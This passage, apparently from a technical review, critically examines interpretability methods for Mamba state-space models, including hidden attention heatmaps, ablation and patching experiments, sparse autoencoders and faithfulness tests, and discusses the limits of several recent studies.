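The channel's value before the convolution also has an arbitrary scale. Multiplying a channel's row of the input projection by 10 and dividing its convolution weights by 10 leaves the value after the convolution, and everything later, unchanged. But the whole-block weight, which multiplies the value before the convolution, becomes a tenth as large. An average of whole-block weights over channels can therefore change when the model's behaviour doesn't. Training may keep the scales similar, but the architecture doesn't require it. Contributions avoid the problem because they include the value.

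### Arbitrary scales in B, C and the state

Heatmaps of the state coordinates need even more care. In Mamba-1, one can multiply the weights that produce the m-th entry of B by any non-zero number c and divide those for the m-th entry of C by c. Coordinate m then becomes c times as large in every channel, but the output contains only the product

$$\frac{C_{i,m}}{c}\;\cdot\;c\,B_{j,m} = C_{i,m}\,B_{j,m},$$

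so the model behaves exactly as before. With c = 100, a coordinate that looked empty beside its neighbours would dominate the heatmap. With c = −1, its colours would switch from positive to negative.

Raw heatmaps of B, C or the state therefore can't show which of two coordinates matters more. One can still compare a single coordinate across positions or across a layer's channels, because the factor c is the same in each case. Multiplying each state coordinate by its entry of C removes the ambiguity and gives the terms the channel sums to produce its output.

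The coordinates in Mamba-1 are still distinct, because each decays at its own rate. In Mamba-2, they all decay together within a head, and the recurrence uses B and C only through their inner product. One can therefore mix the coordinates with any invertible matrix, and apply the matching inverse to C, without changing what the head remembers or outputs. For example, if B is (1, 0) and C is (1, 1), their inner product is 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41). The inner product is still 1, although the first entry of C has gone from 1 to 0.

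The released Mamba-2 code applies a convolution and SiLU to each entry of B and C before the recurrence, which fixes their axes in the trained weights, much as it does for channels. Inside the recurrence, though, a single state coordinate has no role of its own, so a claim such as "coordinate 17 stores the subject" needs strong evidence.

### Copies, cancellation and ways to test a channel

Switching a channel off can fail to show that it carries a fact. If ten channels hold copies of the fact, removing one may barely change the answer. Two channels can also hold the same fact while their columns of the output projection cancel, so nothing from them reaches the residual stream.

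Removal can also make an unrelated channel look important. Later layers may rely on a channel for an offset that is the same in every text. Setting the channel to zero would then ruin the answer even if the channel carried no information about the question.

Activation patching is a better test of content. For example, one could run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then copy one channel's memory after "Colosseum" into the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that memory contained something that distinguishes the two landmarks. If the answer moves only when one copies 200 channels, the result suggests that a combination of channels carries the information, rather than a single channel.

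Researchers also train probes, simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the numbers contain the information, but the model may not use it. Some of the information may come directly from the input, so researchers need to compare the probe with probes trained on the raw input and on an untrained model's internal numbers.

### Cutting connections between tokens

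Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, tested where a model gets a fact from. They used 672 statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that all their models completed correctly. They set the hidden attention weights between chosen earlier tokens and the last token to zero in every channel of nine consecutive layers, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed.

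Cutting the last token off from the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-late layers caused a clear drop in every model, including Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and the Transformer GPT-2. Cutting it off from the words that express the relation ("is owned by") hurt GPT-2 mainly in the earliest layers but affected the Mamba models in later ones. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also depended strongly on the first token of the text.

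These are interventions, so they give much stronger evidence than heatmaps do that the answer depends on a connection. But Endy and colleagues point out that their method doesn't show what information passes through the connection. Cutting the connection also leaves some of the subject's influence in place, because the subject can still act through the convolution and by changing the step sizes.

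Such changes can be hard to interpret. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's connection to itself in the final nine layers raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. Endy and colleagues call this surprising and leave it for future work. Cutting the connection had one of the largest effects in the study, but it is very unlikely that the connection was supplying the answer.

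A nine-layer window covers 37.5% of the smallest Mamba's 24 layers, and the cuts hurt small models much more than large ones. Smaller windows gave weaker but more localized effects.

Endy and colleagues split the channels into groups by decay rate rather than studying them individually. They call the slowest-decaying third "context-dependent" and the fastest-decaying third "context-independent". In a layer of the 130-million-parameter Mamba-1, each third has 512 channels. Cutting the connections from the subject to the last token in the context-dependent channels had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the context-independent channels had little or no effect.

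They interpret this as slow channels moving information between tokens and fast channels enriching single tokens. The first claim is well supported for information about the subject. However, a fast channel has almost no weight left at the distance between the subject and the last token, so cutting its connection removes almost nothing. The test would also give the same result whether the 512 slow channels each carried different information or all carried the same information.

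The second half has less support because the experiment doesn't measure the enrichment of single tokens. Endy and colleagues also suggest that one could safely prune many of the fast channels, but cutting one connection doesn't show that a model can work without the entire channel. They classify channels only by the learned decay rate A, so a channel with a slow rate and large step sizes would count as context-dependent even if its state decayed quickly.

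The paper's methods section describes setting the channels' outputs to zero, while its experiments section describes cutting only the channels' connections from the subject. Setting the outputs to zero would also remove everything the channels carry from other tokens.

### Learned features instead of channels

If meaning lies in combinations of channels or dimensions, researchers can look for those combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, is a direction in the space of those vectors, and researchers interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it most.

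In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the residual streams of Mamba-130M and Pythia-70M, halfway through each network. The Mamba autoencoder had 12,288 features for 768 residual dimensions. They recorded where each feature was active across 10 million tokens of Wikipedia.

Some Mamba features seemed to have a single meaning. One was most active on the "External links" heading near the end of an article, and another on the slashes in web addresses. But a third responded to slashes in web addresses, the hyphen in "K-12", times in tables and capital letters in a Spanish film title. Nagaraj and colleagues call this mixed feature a "junk drawer" and suggest that Mamba's limited memory forces unrelated things into one feature. They compare it with one Pythia feature that responds only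 to line breaks after times in tables.

A single pair can't establish a difference between architectures, especially since Pythia's dictionary was almost three times as large and could divide features more finely. The suggestion that heading features reset Mamba's memory is also untested. If they do, step sizes should be larger at those headings, which one could check directly.

Nagaraj and colleagues' main finding is that 99.98% of Mamba's features have a close match in Pythia. They scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens where both were active by the number where at least one was. The best matches scored between 0.234 and 0.412, and any score above 0.35 counted as a close match. They chose this threshold from the data and had no random baseline. Two unrelated features that were each active on 57% of tokens would score 0.40 by chance, so the finding is weak evidence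 that the models learned the same concepts.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) applies an autoencoder to what a layer writes to its memory. The autoencoder's dictionary entries, called atoms, have the same form as the write for one token, so Young could replace a head's write at one position with an atom and let the model continue. Substituting a good atom should change the model's predictions less than deleting the write.

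In one head of a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, substituting the atom changed the predictions less than deletion did in 88.08% of 2,500 cases. The median divergence from the original predictions was 0.97 with the atom, 1.62 with deletion and 2.32 with a random atom (0 would mean no change). This is good evidence that the atoms capture something that later computation uses, although the replacement was far from perfect.

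Other tests on Mamba-2 failed. A formula for predicting how an atom would change the scores of output words had an R² of 0.98 on Gated DeltaNet, another recurrent layer, but −0.07 on Mamba-2, which is worse than always predicting the average. Memory edits that made chosen words appear with Gated DeltaNet had no effect on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. An atom's similarity to the model's own write also had almost no correlation with how well the atom worked as a replacement.

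Young links the weaker fit to the form of the write, which he describes as diagonal in Mamba-2 and rank-one in Gated DeltaNet. But for each pair of coordinate and channel, a Mamba-2 head writes the product of Δ, an entry of B and the channel's value. These products also form a rank-one matrix, so the difference in fit needs another explanation.

The atoms with the clearest descriptions come from Gated DeltaNet. One responds to punctuation beside the numerals in lists, and another to pieces of names that the text has just introduced. Even for this model, retraining the autoencoder from a different random start reproduced fewer than 1% of the individual atoms, so a label for one atom may describe one run of the autoencoder more than it describes the model. Young found that the balance between two broad types of atom was much more stable.

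Both studies look for meaning in patterns across many dimensions, so they don't show that single channels are meaningless. A channel could still happen to align with one feature. Measuring how much each feature depends on its most important channel could reveal such cases.

### "Activation subspaces" and a bottleneck at layer 20

Other work uses the hidden attention weights to choose what to change. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Sunku Mohan, Gupta et al., 2026, ICML) reports that amplifying part of one layer improves Mamba's performance without retraining.

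They average a layer's hidden attention matrices and turn the result into one importance score per token. They then use these scores as weights to sum the layer's vectors across all positions, which gives 768 numbers for Mamba-130M. They describe the scores as measuring how strongly each token contributes, but the printed formula averages each row of the matrix, which measures how much each position reads.

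The paper calls individual entries of this summary "subspaces". It labels 668 of the 768 entries (87%) "Δ-sensitive" because their values vary most between texts, but this selection doesn't measure how they respond to Δ. The entries aren't channels, since a layer of this model has 1,536 channels.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues locate a bottleneck in layer 20 of 24, where an entropy measure of how the layer uses its parameters peaks at 1.19, compared with 0.92 in the next layer. They attribute the bottleneck mainly to the learned offset in the step size. In their conference slides, they place it between 82.8% and 89.6% of the way through the model in five sizes of Mamba. However, they treat the entropy peak as a bottleneck in the paper but equate low entropy with one in the slides, so it's unclear what the similar position across sizes means.

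To steer the model, they multiplied 435 entries in layer 20 by 5 and another 155 by 2. They report an average improvement of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. For Mamba-130M, accuracy at finding a fact in a long text rose from 84% to 92%. The table shows two of their checks on the choice of layer. In one, they removed a layer's activations, and in the other, they steered different layers on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

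| Layer | Accuracy after removal (63.5% before) | IFEval accuracy after steering (72.5% before) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 56.5% | 65.0% |
| 19 | 33.0% | 69.0% |
| 20 | 77.0% | 72.5% |
| 21 | 32.0% | 59.0% |
| 22 | 8.0% | 61.0% |

Layer 20 stands out, but steering it only matched the unmodified model on IFEval, where the paper elsewhere reports its biggest gain. Removing the layer's activations worked better than leaving them alone. If amplifying and removing activations both improve a model, the improvement is weak evidence of what they carry.

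When the researchers removed the 668 Δ-sensitive entries one at a time, 435 of the removals lowered accuracy by at least 2%. Yet they report that removing Δ-sensitive entries together raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. These results could both be true if the entries depend strongly on one another, but then the effect of removing one entry doesn't measure the information it carries.

To test factual knowledge, they compared the model's perplexity on fill-in-the-blank prompts before and after disrupting the selected entries. They report a rise of 394.1% for Mamba and infer that relatively few overlapping subspaces encode the knowledge. That figure matches only one of the nine relations in their table, a television programme's original network, and the median rise is 128%.

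Their own overlap figures are evidence against compact storage. For facts related to the capital of France, the sets of "knowledge subspaces" in the first layer had about 744 entries in common when the facts shared a relation and 749 when they didn't. Sets that include nearly the whole layer for every fact can't show where one fact is stored. The sets became more specific only towards the end, with overlaps of 483 and 468 entries, respectively, in the last layer.

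Sunku Mohan and colleagues also label some single entries as detectors for words or phrases. Their rule, as they describe it, requires an entry to be consistently high on a particular token, but the entry could be equally high on others. They also used patching to test groups of dimensions that they call circuits. Groups found with a sparse autoencoder scored 0.72 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency, compared with 0.55 and 0.42 for groups found with probes. They conclude that no circuit is sufficient alone and that the model's behaviour comes from circuits working together.

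### Step sizes as a signal of market conditions

A channel's step size looks easier to interpret than its stored value because it directly controls what the channel writes and forgets. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, examined whether step sizes in a forecasting model reflect rising, falling or sideways markets. They trained a six-layer Mamba with 512 channels per layer on about 21 years of daily data for large American companies.

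An earlier version of their work seemed to show that they do. A classifier using sparse-autoencoder features identified the market condition with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. Between 497 and 512 of the 512 channels appeared to carry information about that condition, and the researchers described one layer as a crisis detector.

Roy and colleagues then found two sources of leakage. Three of the model's inputs overlapped with the variables they had used to label the market conditions, and an extra part of the training had taught the model to predict the labels. When they removed both, the F1 score fell to 0.398. A simple classifier on the raw inputs scored 0.435, and features from an untrained Mamba scored 0.364. With only one source, the score didn't exceed about 0.40, so the perfect result required both.

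The differences in step size almost disappeared as well. The average step size stayed between 0.717 and 0.732 across all layers and market conditions, and it differed by about 1% between rising and falling markets. For individual channels, market condition explained roughly 3% of the variation. With more than 200,000 input windows, differences far too small to matter can still be statistically significant. Roy and colleagues withdrew both the channel count and the crisis detector.

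The averages also suggest that this model makes little use of its step sizes, because the observed values are only slightly above 0.693, the step size that the paper's equations give for a score of zero. Channels that move in opposite directions could cancel out in an average, but the effects in individual channels are also small, so a strong market signal is unlikely.

After the controls, a small group of features still correlated with outside indicators of market stress that the model never received. Removing the active features in the last layer raised the prediction error by 0.122, compared with about 0.00002 for removing the same number of random features. The active features therefore affect the output, but the model had no skill at predicting returns on new data, so this result can't show that they carry useful information about the market.

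## Whether the pictures are faithful to the model

Roy and colleagues withdrew a perfect-looking result after controlling for leakage. Researchers have mostly used weaker checks on heatmaps of Mamba models, some of which measure only whether a map looks right to people.

Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them. A heatmap that highlights the water is faithful to the classifier, although most people would call it wrong. Outlining the boat instead would make the heatmap plausible but misleading. A heatmap can be both faithful and plausible only if the classifier uses the boat itself.

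Whether a map is faithful also depends on what it is used to claim. Hidden attention weights reproduce a channel's output exactly, so they faithfully describe the arithmetic for one input. The derivation doesn't support the stronger claim that the prediction depended on the tokens with the highest weights, though people usually read a heatmap that way.

### The dispute over Transformer attention

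Researchers argued about the same claim before Mamba existed. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied text classifiers and question-answering models in which a recurrent network encodes the words and one attention layer combines them. The attention weights agreed only modestly with gradients and with the change in output when a word was left out. Shuffling the weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed often changed the output little, and for many texts Jain and Wallace could construct very different weights that gave almost the same prediction. They argued that it is therefore misleading to present a heatmap of any one set of weights as the reason for the prediction.

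Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, mainly to the second experiment. A model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so weights swapped in for a single text may not be ones any trained model would produce. They therefore trained whole models to give the same predictions with different weights. When they passed both sets of weights to a simpler classifier that sees each word separately, the original weights helped it more. They also retrained the models with uniform weights, and on some datasets these did about as well, so there was little for the learned weights to explain. They also argued that a prediction can have several valid explanations, so a second one doesn't refute the first.

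### Which arguments apply to Mamba

The comparison with gradients and left-out words applies directly to Mamba's hidden attention weights. The toy channel is an extreme case, because token 2 has the largest weight but no contribution and a negative removal effect. The comparison should keep the signs of the weights.

Constructing different weights with the same output proves much less for Mamba than for softmax attention, because it is too easy. Mamba's weights don't have to be positive or sum to 1, as softmax weights do. In the toy channel, token 2's input is 0, so raising its weight from 1.820 to 100 leaves the last output at 0.530.

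The objection that swapped-in weights are unrealistic is stronger for Mamba. Swapping the first two weights in the toy channel's last row would give 1.820, 0.030 and 0.5. From row 2 to row 3, token 1's weight would then have to grow 36-fold while token 2's fell to a hundredth of its value. The channel can't do this, because it stores both tokens in the same number and their weights must change by the same factor. A channel with 16 state coordinates can produce more varied rows, but each row is still a mixture of 16 patterns over the earlier tokens. A shuffled row over 1,000 tokens is almost certainly not such a mixture.

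Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, ran a close equivalent of the uniform-weights test on MambaVision, a hybrid vision model whose smallest version has six Mamba mixers and six attention blocks. In all six mixers, they replaced Δ, B and C at each position with their averages over 256 images, so every image had the same hidden attention matrices.

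Without image-specific weights in the six mixers, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.79 points, from 82.19%. Disabling the mixers altogether lowered it by 3.90 points, so about 80% of their contribution did not depend on image-specific weights. In the two larger versions, the share was 68% and 72%. A heatmap of one of these mixers may therefore look much the same for every image, and any differences have a small effect on accuracy. Most of the effect came from B and C, while the step sizes behaved almost like a fixed schedule over positions.

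This result doesn't extend to all Mamba models. Kousar and Zia applied the same code to a Mamba-130M language model that had to continue random sequences it had already seen once. Its copying accuracy was 19%, and freezing either B or C reduced it to zero. Copying depends entirely on weights that change with the input, so there is much more for heatmaps to show in this task.

The same study suggests that many small weights can matter together even when each is too small to see in a heatmap. In the mixers that handle 196 patches, each patch's row had 90% of its absolute weight on only 23 to 55 patches, mostly nearby. Freezing the parameters lowered accuracy, and then cutting each mixer's filter to the latest 32 patches lowered it by another 1.4 to 1.6 points, a larger drop than freezing had caused. Rescaling the remaining weights to restore their total didn't help. However, the test cut a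 frozen filter rather than the live weights.

### Masking parts of the input

Perturbation tests are the most direct way to check whether a prediction depended on certain inputs. But a photograph with half its patches blacked out is unlike anything in the training data, so the prediction may fail because the image looks strange rather than because the missing patches contained the evidence. Ali and colleagues' suspicion about Vision Mamba and blacked-out patches is based on this concern.

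In a recurrent model, the black patches also act on the memory. Masking 90% of an image replaces 176 of its 196 patches. If the product of a black patch's step size and the magnitude of A is 0.05, 176 black patches shrink a state coordinate to about 0.015% of its value. If the product is 0.001, the coordinate keeps 84%. The same test could therefore erase the model's memory of the visible patches or leave it mostly intact, depending on the step sizes the model computes for black patches. Publishing those step sizes would show which happened.

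Comparing two heatmaps on the same model avoids part of the problem, since both are tested with the same black patches. But a map can still score well for reasons unrelated to the image. Patches near the classification token tend to influence it more, so a map that always ranks those patches first has an advantage. Scoring each image with a different image's map would measure this advantage, because that map has the usual position bias and smoothness but no information about the image being scored.

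Retraining the model on masked images would make them familiar to it, but the test would then measure how much information the remaining pixels contain for a new model, rather than what information the original model used.

### Outlines of objects

Segmentation tests avoid this problem because they don't alter the image, but they also don't measure which parts of it the model used. A faithful map of the boat classifier would score close to zero, and a method that outlined objects regardless of the model would score highest.

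Photographs tend to have their subject in the middle, so even an uninformative heatmap can score well. If an object fills 40% of an image and lies inside a central square that covers half of it, using the square as the heatmap gives an mIoU of 0.82, well above the 0.625 of the best whole-block map. A fixed square would score lower on a real dataset, where objects vary more in size and position, but its score there is the natural baseline for these tables.

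A segmentation score can still be useful when someone knows what the model relies on. For example, one could train a classifier on images in which a small symbol in one corner determines the label, and confirm that moving the symbol changes the prediction. A faithful map would then have to highlight the symbol, even if that looks odd.

### Tasks with known answers

When a model copies random tokens, we know which input token is the right one for each output, without planting any symbols. Pitorro and Treviso's copying test is therefore the clearest evidence that a Mamba map can find the right token.

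The diagonal is known to be the right map only for tokens that the model copies correctly. Pitorro and Treviso trained their models for the copying task, but the pretrained model that Kousar and Zia tested got four out of five copied tokens wrong.

The test also rewards a map only for finding one stored value, so it barely tests how the map treats tokens that act by erasing others. Such tokens can dominate the output, as the toy channel shows. Ordinary predictions combine many weak clues, and nobody knows the correct map for them. A method with a good copying score is therefore worth trying on text, but a bad score is a serious warning only if the method was meant to locate single sources.

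### Why the rankings conflict

MambaLRP did poorly in one paper's test and well in another's. On copying, its AUC was 0.40, which is worse than guessing and less than half that of hidden attention. But in the masking tests of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, it clearly beat rollout of hidden attention. In both papers, the researchers' own method came first.

The other copying scores show that MambaLRP's ranking was partly right. Its recall was 0.20, while a random ranking would have a recall of about 0.06 because only 5.9% of the pairs were correct. It placed a good number of correct pairs near the top and many others near the bottom. One possible reason is that a source token's neighbours were also counted as correct. These neighbours make up 98 of the 148 correct pairs, so a method that gives them little or negative relevance scores much lower, even if it finds every true source.

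Negative values could contribute in another way, because a source token with negative relevance ranks below tokens that the model ignored. However, LaTIM's ALTI-Logit scores can also be negative, and they still reached 0.85. Scoring the exact diagonal alone, with both signed and absolute values, would distinguish between these explanations.

The way each test is built also suits a different method. MambaLRP divides up the score of the predicted class, and the masking test measures how that score changes. LaTIM's contribution vectors describe what one token adds at another position, which is what the copying test checks. Pitorro and Treviso also evaluated LaTIM and hidden attention at the layer that seemed to do the copying, while MambaLRP is designed to trace relevance through the whole network.

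Two masking tests can disagree if they measure the output differently. Ali and colleagues tracked accuracy on images, while Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tracked the predicted class's score. When Kousar and Zia froze the Mamba parameters, accuracy fell, but the average log-probability of the correct class rose because the model became more confident.

A result for "MambaLRP" may refer to either of two versions. The one Stefani and colleagues describe holds the gate constant and sends all the relevance through the recurrence. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use a half-and-half rule instead, which did clearly better in their tests.

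LaTIM has the better evidence for locating sources and MambaLRP for predicting the effect of masking, so for now it makes little sense to ask which method is the most faithful in general. We would learn much more from one team running both methods on both tasks, with the same models and the same treatment of signs, than from another paper with its own benchmark.

### Comparison with human gaze

Stefani and colleagues compared heatmaps with recordings of where people looked. They fine-tuned three classifiers (the convolutional network ResNet-50, a vision Transformer and the base version of Vision Mamba) on three kinds of image. None of the models was trained on the gaze data.

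The three sets of recordings reflect quite different activities. For the bird photographs, 25 non-experts compared two similar species and then had three seconds to classify a single image. One radiologist read the 1,083 chest X-rays. Twenty people looked freely at 120 photographs of faces for three seconds each, without having to name the emotion.

The researchers used a different heatmap method for each architecture, with MambaLRP for Vision Mamba. They set negative relevance to zero, because the amount people look at something can't be negative, and scaled every map to sum to 1. The table gives two of their measures on the test images. Overlap is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, so identical maps score 1 and maps that share no area score 0. Correlation measures whether the two maps rise and fall in the same places. The ResNet-50 rows use Grad-CAM, one of three methods the researchers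 tried on that network.

| Images | Model | Accuracy | Overlap with gaze | Correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Birds | Transformer | 87.6% | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Birds | Vision Mamba | 84.3% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| X-rays | ResNet-50 | 78.5% | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| X-rays | Transformer | 81.3% | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| X-rays | Vision Mamba | 63.6% | 0.82 | −0.01 |
| Faces | ResNet-50 | 96.3% | 0.62 | 0.68 |
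| Faces | Transformer | 97.9% | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Faces | Vision Mamba | 97.2% | 0.36 | −0.11 |

Of the models tested on X-rays, Vision Mamba was the closest to human gaze, measured by overlap, and the least accurate. On faces, it was more accurate than ResNet-50 but much further from human gaze. On X-rays, freezing most of the Transformer's weights during fine-tuning raised its overlap with human gaze from 0.48 to 0.65 and lowered its accuracy from 81.3% to 73.8%.

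Stefani and colleagues interpret the X-ray result for Vision Mamba as a map that finds the right region but gets the intensities wrong. The numbers also fit a map with almost no pattern. A completely even map has an overlap of 0.83 with a gaze map spread evenly over 70% of the image, and random variation in the map would give a correlation near zero, as in the table. The researchers describe the Mamba maps they show as highly localised, which is hard to reconcile with such a high overlap. Their tables don't include an even map for comparison.

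A higher score for matching human gaze still wouldn't be evidence that a heatmap is faithful to the model. Gaze shows which parts of an image people inspected, and the model needn't have used the same parts. If it recognised pneumonia from a scanner's label in the corner, a faithful heatmap would differ from the radiologist's gaze. Stefani and colleagues accept this limit and say they don't treat resemblance to people as a measure of quality. Their study also can't show that Mamba itself caused the low scores on birds and faces, because the architecture and the heatmap method changed together. They didn't test hidden attention weights.

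### Removing a component and a control of the same size

Interventions inside the network seem to give more reliable evidence. If removing a block or a channel makes the model perform worse, people conclude that what it computed was important. Kousar and Zia tested this inference in the three sizes of MambaVision, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

They removed a block by replacing its output with its average over the reference images. This changes the residual stream, and any change of that size at that point may disrupt the network. As a control, they made the same change with its channels shuffled, which keeps its size at every patch and its location but no longer matches what the block computed. They averaged the results over ten shuffles per block.

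In the smallest MambaVision, the controls lowered the score almost exactly as much as the real removals did. Removing one attention block lowered it by 1.13 points, more than any other removal, so that block would count as the most important in the model under a standard analysis. Its shuffled controls lowered the score by 1.29 points on average. A second control, which flipped the signs of random channels instead of shuffling them, gave nearly the same overall result.

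The researchers also ran the test on two Transformers, DeiT-Small and Swin-T, to check that it could detect a difference. In the last column, 0 means the controls fully reproduce the damage, and 1 means the differences between real and control damage are as large as the damage itself.

| Model | Average damage per block (points) | Blocks where removal was clearly worse than the control | Difference relative to damage |
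|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 6 of 12 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 5 of 12 | 0.91 |

The last column shows that, relative to the damage, MambaVision's blocks differ from their controls about as much as Swin-T's do, so MambaVision is not a special case in this respect. It stands out because losing any single block does it little damage.

The model lost 3.90 points without any of its six Mamba mixers, nearly four times the sum of the losses from removing each one separately. It lost only 1.80 points in a control that kept the changes in different blocks aligned with one another. For the six attention blocks, the losses were 20.58 points with removal and 7.81 in the control. A small loss from removing one block therefore doesn't prove that the block does nothing, since the others may compensate. Comparing the two groups with each other is harder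 because MambaVision always places its Mamba mixers before its attention blocks, so the difference may come from depth.

Removing the first Mamba mixer lowered the score by 0.08 points more than the control did on clean images, and by 4.07 points more on images with added noise. Masking alters an image differently from noise, but this result is a reason to doubt that a test on heavily altered images shows how a model treats normal ones.

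The shuffled control shows a weakness in many claims about Mamba's internals. Researchers often compare removing chosen components with removing an equal number of random ones, without matching the size of the change. In the market model of Roy and colleagues, removing the active features raised the error about 6,000 times as much as removing random features. If most of the random features were inactive, removing them changed almost nothing, and the comparison is weak evidence of what the active ones contained. The same concern applies to Mamba Knockout and to experiments that erase selected channels.

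To test what removing a single channel shows, one could send a change of the same size through another channel's column of the output projection. If that does equal damage, the removal is weak evidence about the first channel's content.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test that takes much less work. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. A map that barely changes can't reflect what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, failed this test because its maps mostly responded to edges in the image and so kept showing the outlines of objects. In a second test, the researchers trained a network on random labels and checked whether its maps differed from those of a properly trained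 one.

Nobody appears to have published either test for hidden attention maps. The closest equivalent is from Roy and colleagues, who used an untrained Mamba as a baseline for their classifier. The untrained model scored almost as well as the trained one.

This gap matters because much of the structure in these maps could exist before training. The initial values of A already make weights fade with distance. The scan order determines which patches count as close, and the convolution smooths the whole-block weights. An untrained Vision Mamba may therefore produce bands, a bright area around the classification token and a fairly smooth heatmap. Subtracting this pattern from the trained model's maps would leave the structure that needs an explanation.

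The comparison should use both signed and absolute weights, since random parameters could change the signs completely and leave the brightness almost the same. Passing the test would be only weak evidence that the pictures are faithful, because the misprinted formula from 2024, which puts A outside the exponential, also depends on the trained parameters and would probably pass.

### Maps that prove useful

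Some researchers cite practical results instead. Zimerman and colleagues used whole-block maps for the same kind of prompt explanations as Ali and colleagues. A 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba model's accuracy on the sarcasm task Snarks rose from 44.5% to 56.2%.

In the Snarks task, the model must pick which of two similar sentences is sarcastic, so guessing gives 50%. The model's accuracy rose from slightly below chance to slightly above it. Here too, the extra prompt text may explain some of the gain, so the result is far stronger evidence that the prompts are useful than that the maps are faithful. Adding words chosen by a different model would show how much of the gain depends on this model's own maps.

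Jiang and colleagues had more success with long videos. With a quarter of its visual tokens, their hybrid model began answering roughly four times faster and lost almost no accuracy. But the score that worked left out the decay, so its success doesn't show that the full hidden attention weight is faithful.

The Mamba scores also added little accuracy. Selecting tokens only at the attention layers gave an average accuracy of 61.70%, and using the Mamba layers as well gave 61.98%. After fine-tuning, the figures were 63.27% and 63.34%. FastVID, an older method that removes repetitive tokens without using the question, reached 61.46% on the same model, against 61.97% with every token kept. Long videos contain so much repetition that even a crude selection method can work.

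Jiang and colleagues also found evidence that the retained tokens hold information from the discarded ones. They ran the hybrid with all its tokens and again with only the most important ones from the first layer onward, then compared the vectors of the tokens present in both runs. Partway through the network, these vectors differed by 45°, compared with 22° in a Transformer. The two models differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that the hybrid's retained tokens had absorbed a lot from the others. When the hybrid answers correctly after dropping three quarters of its tokens, it may be using information from the dropped ones that earlier layers had already passed on.
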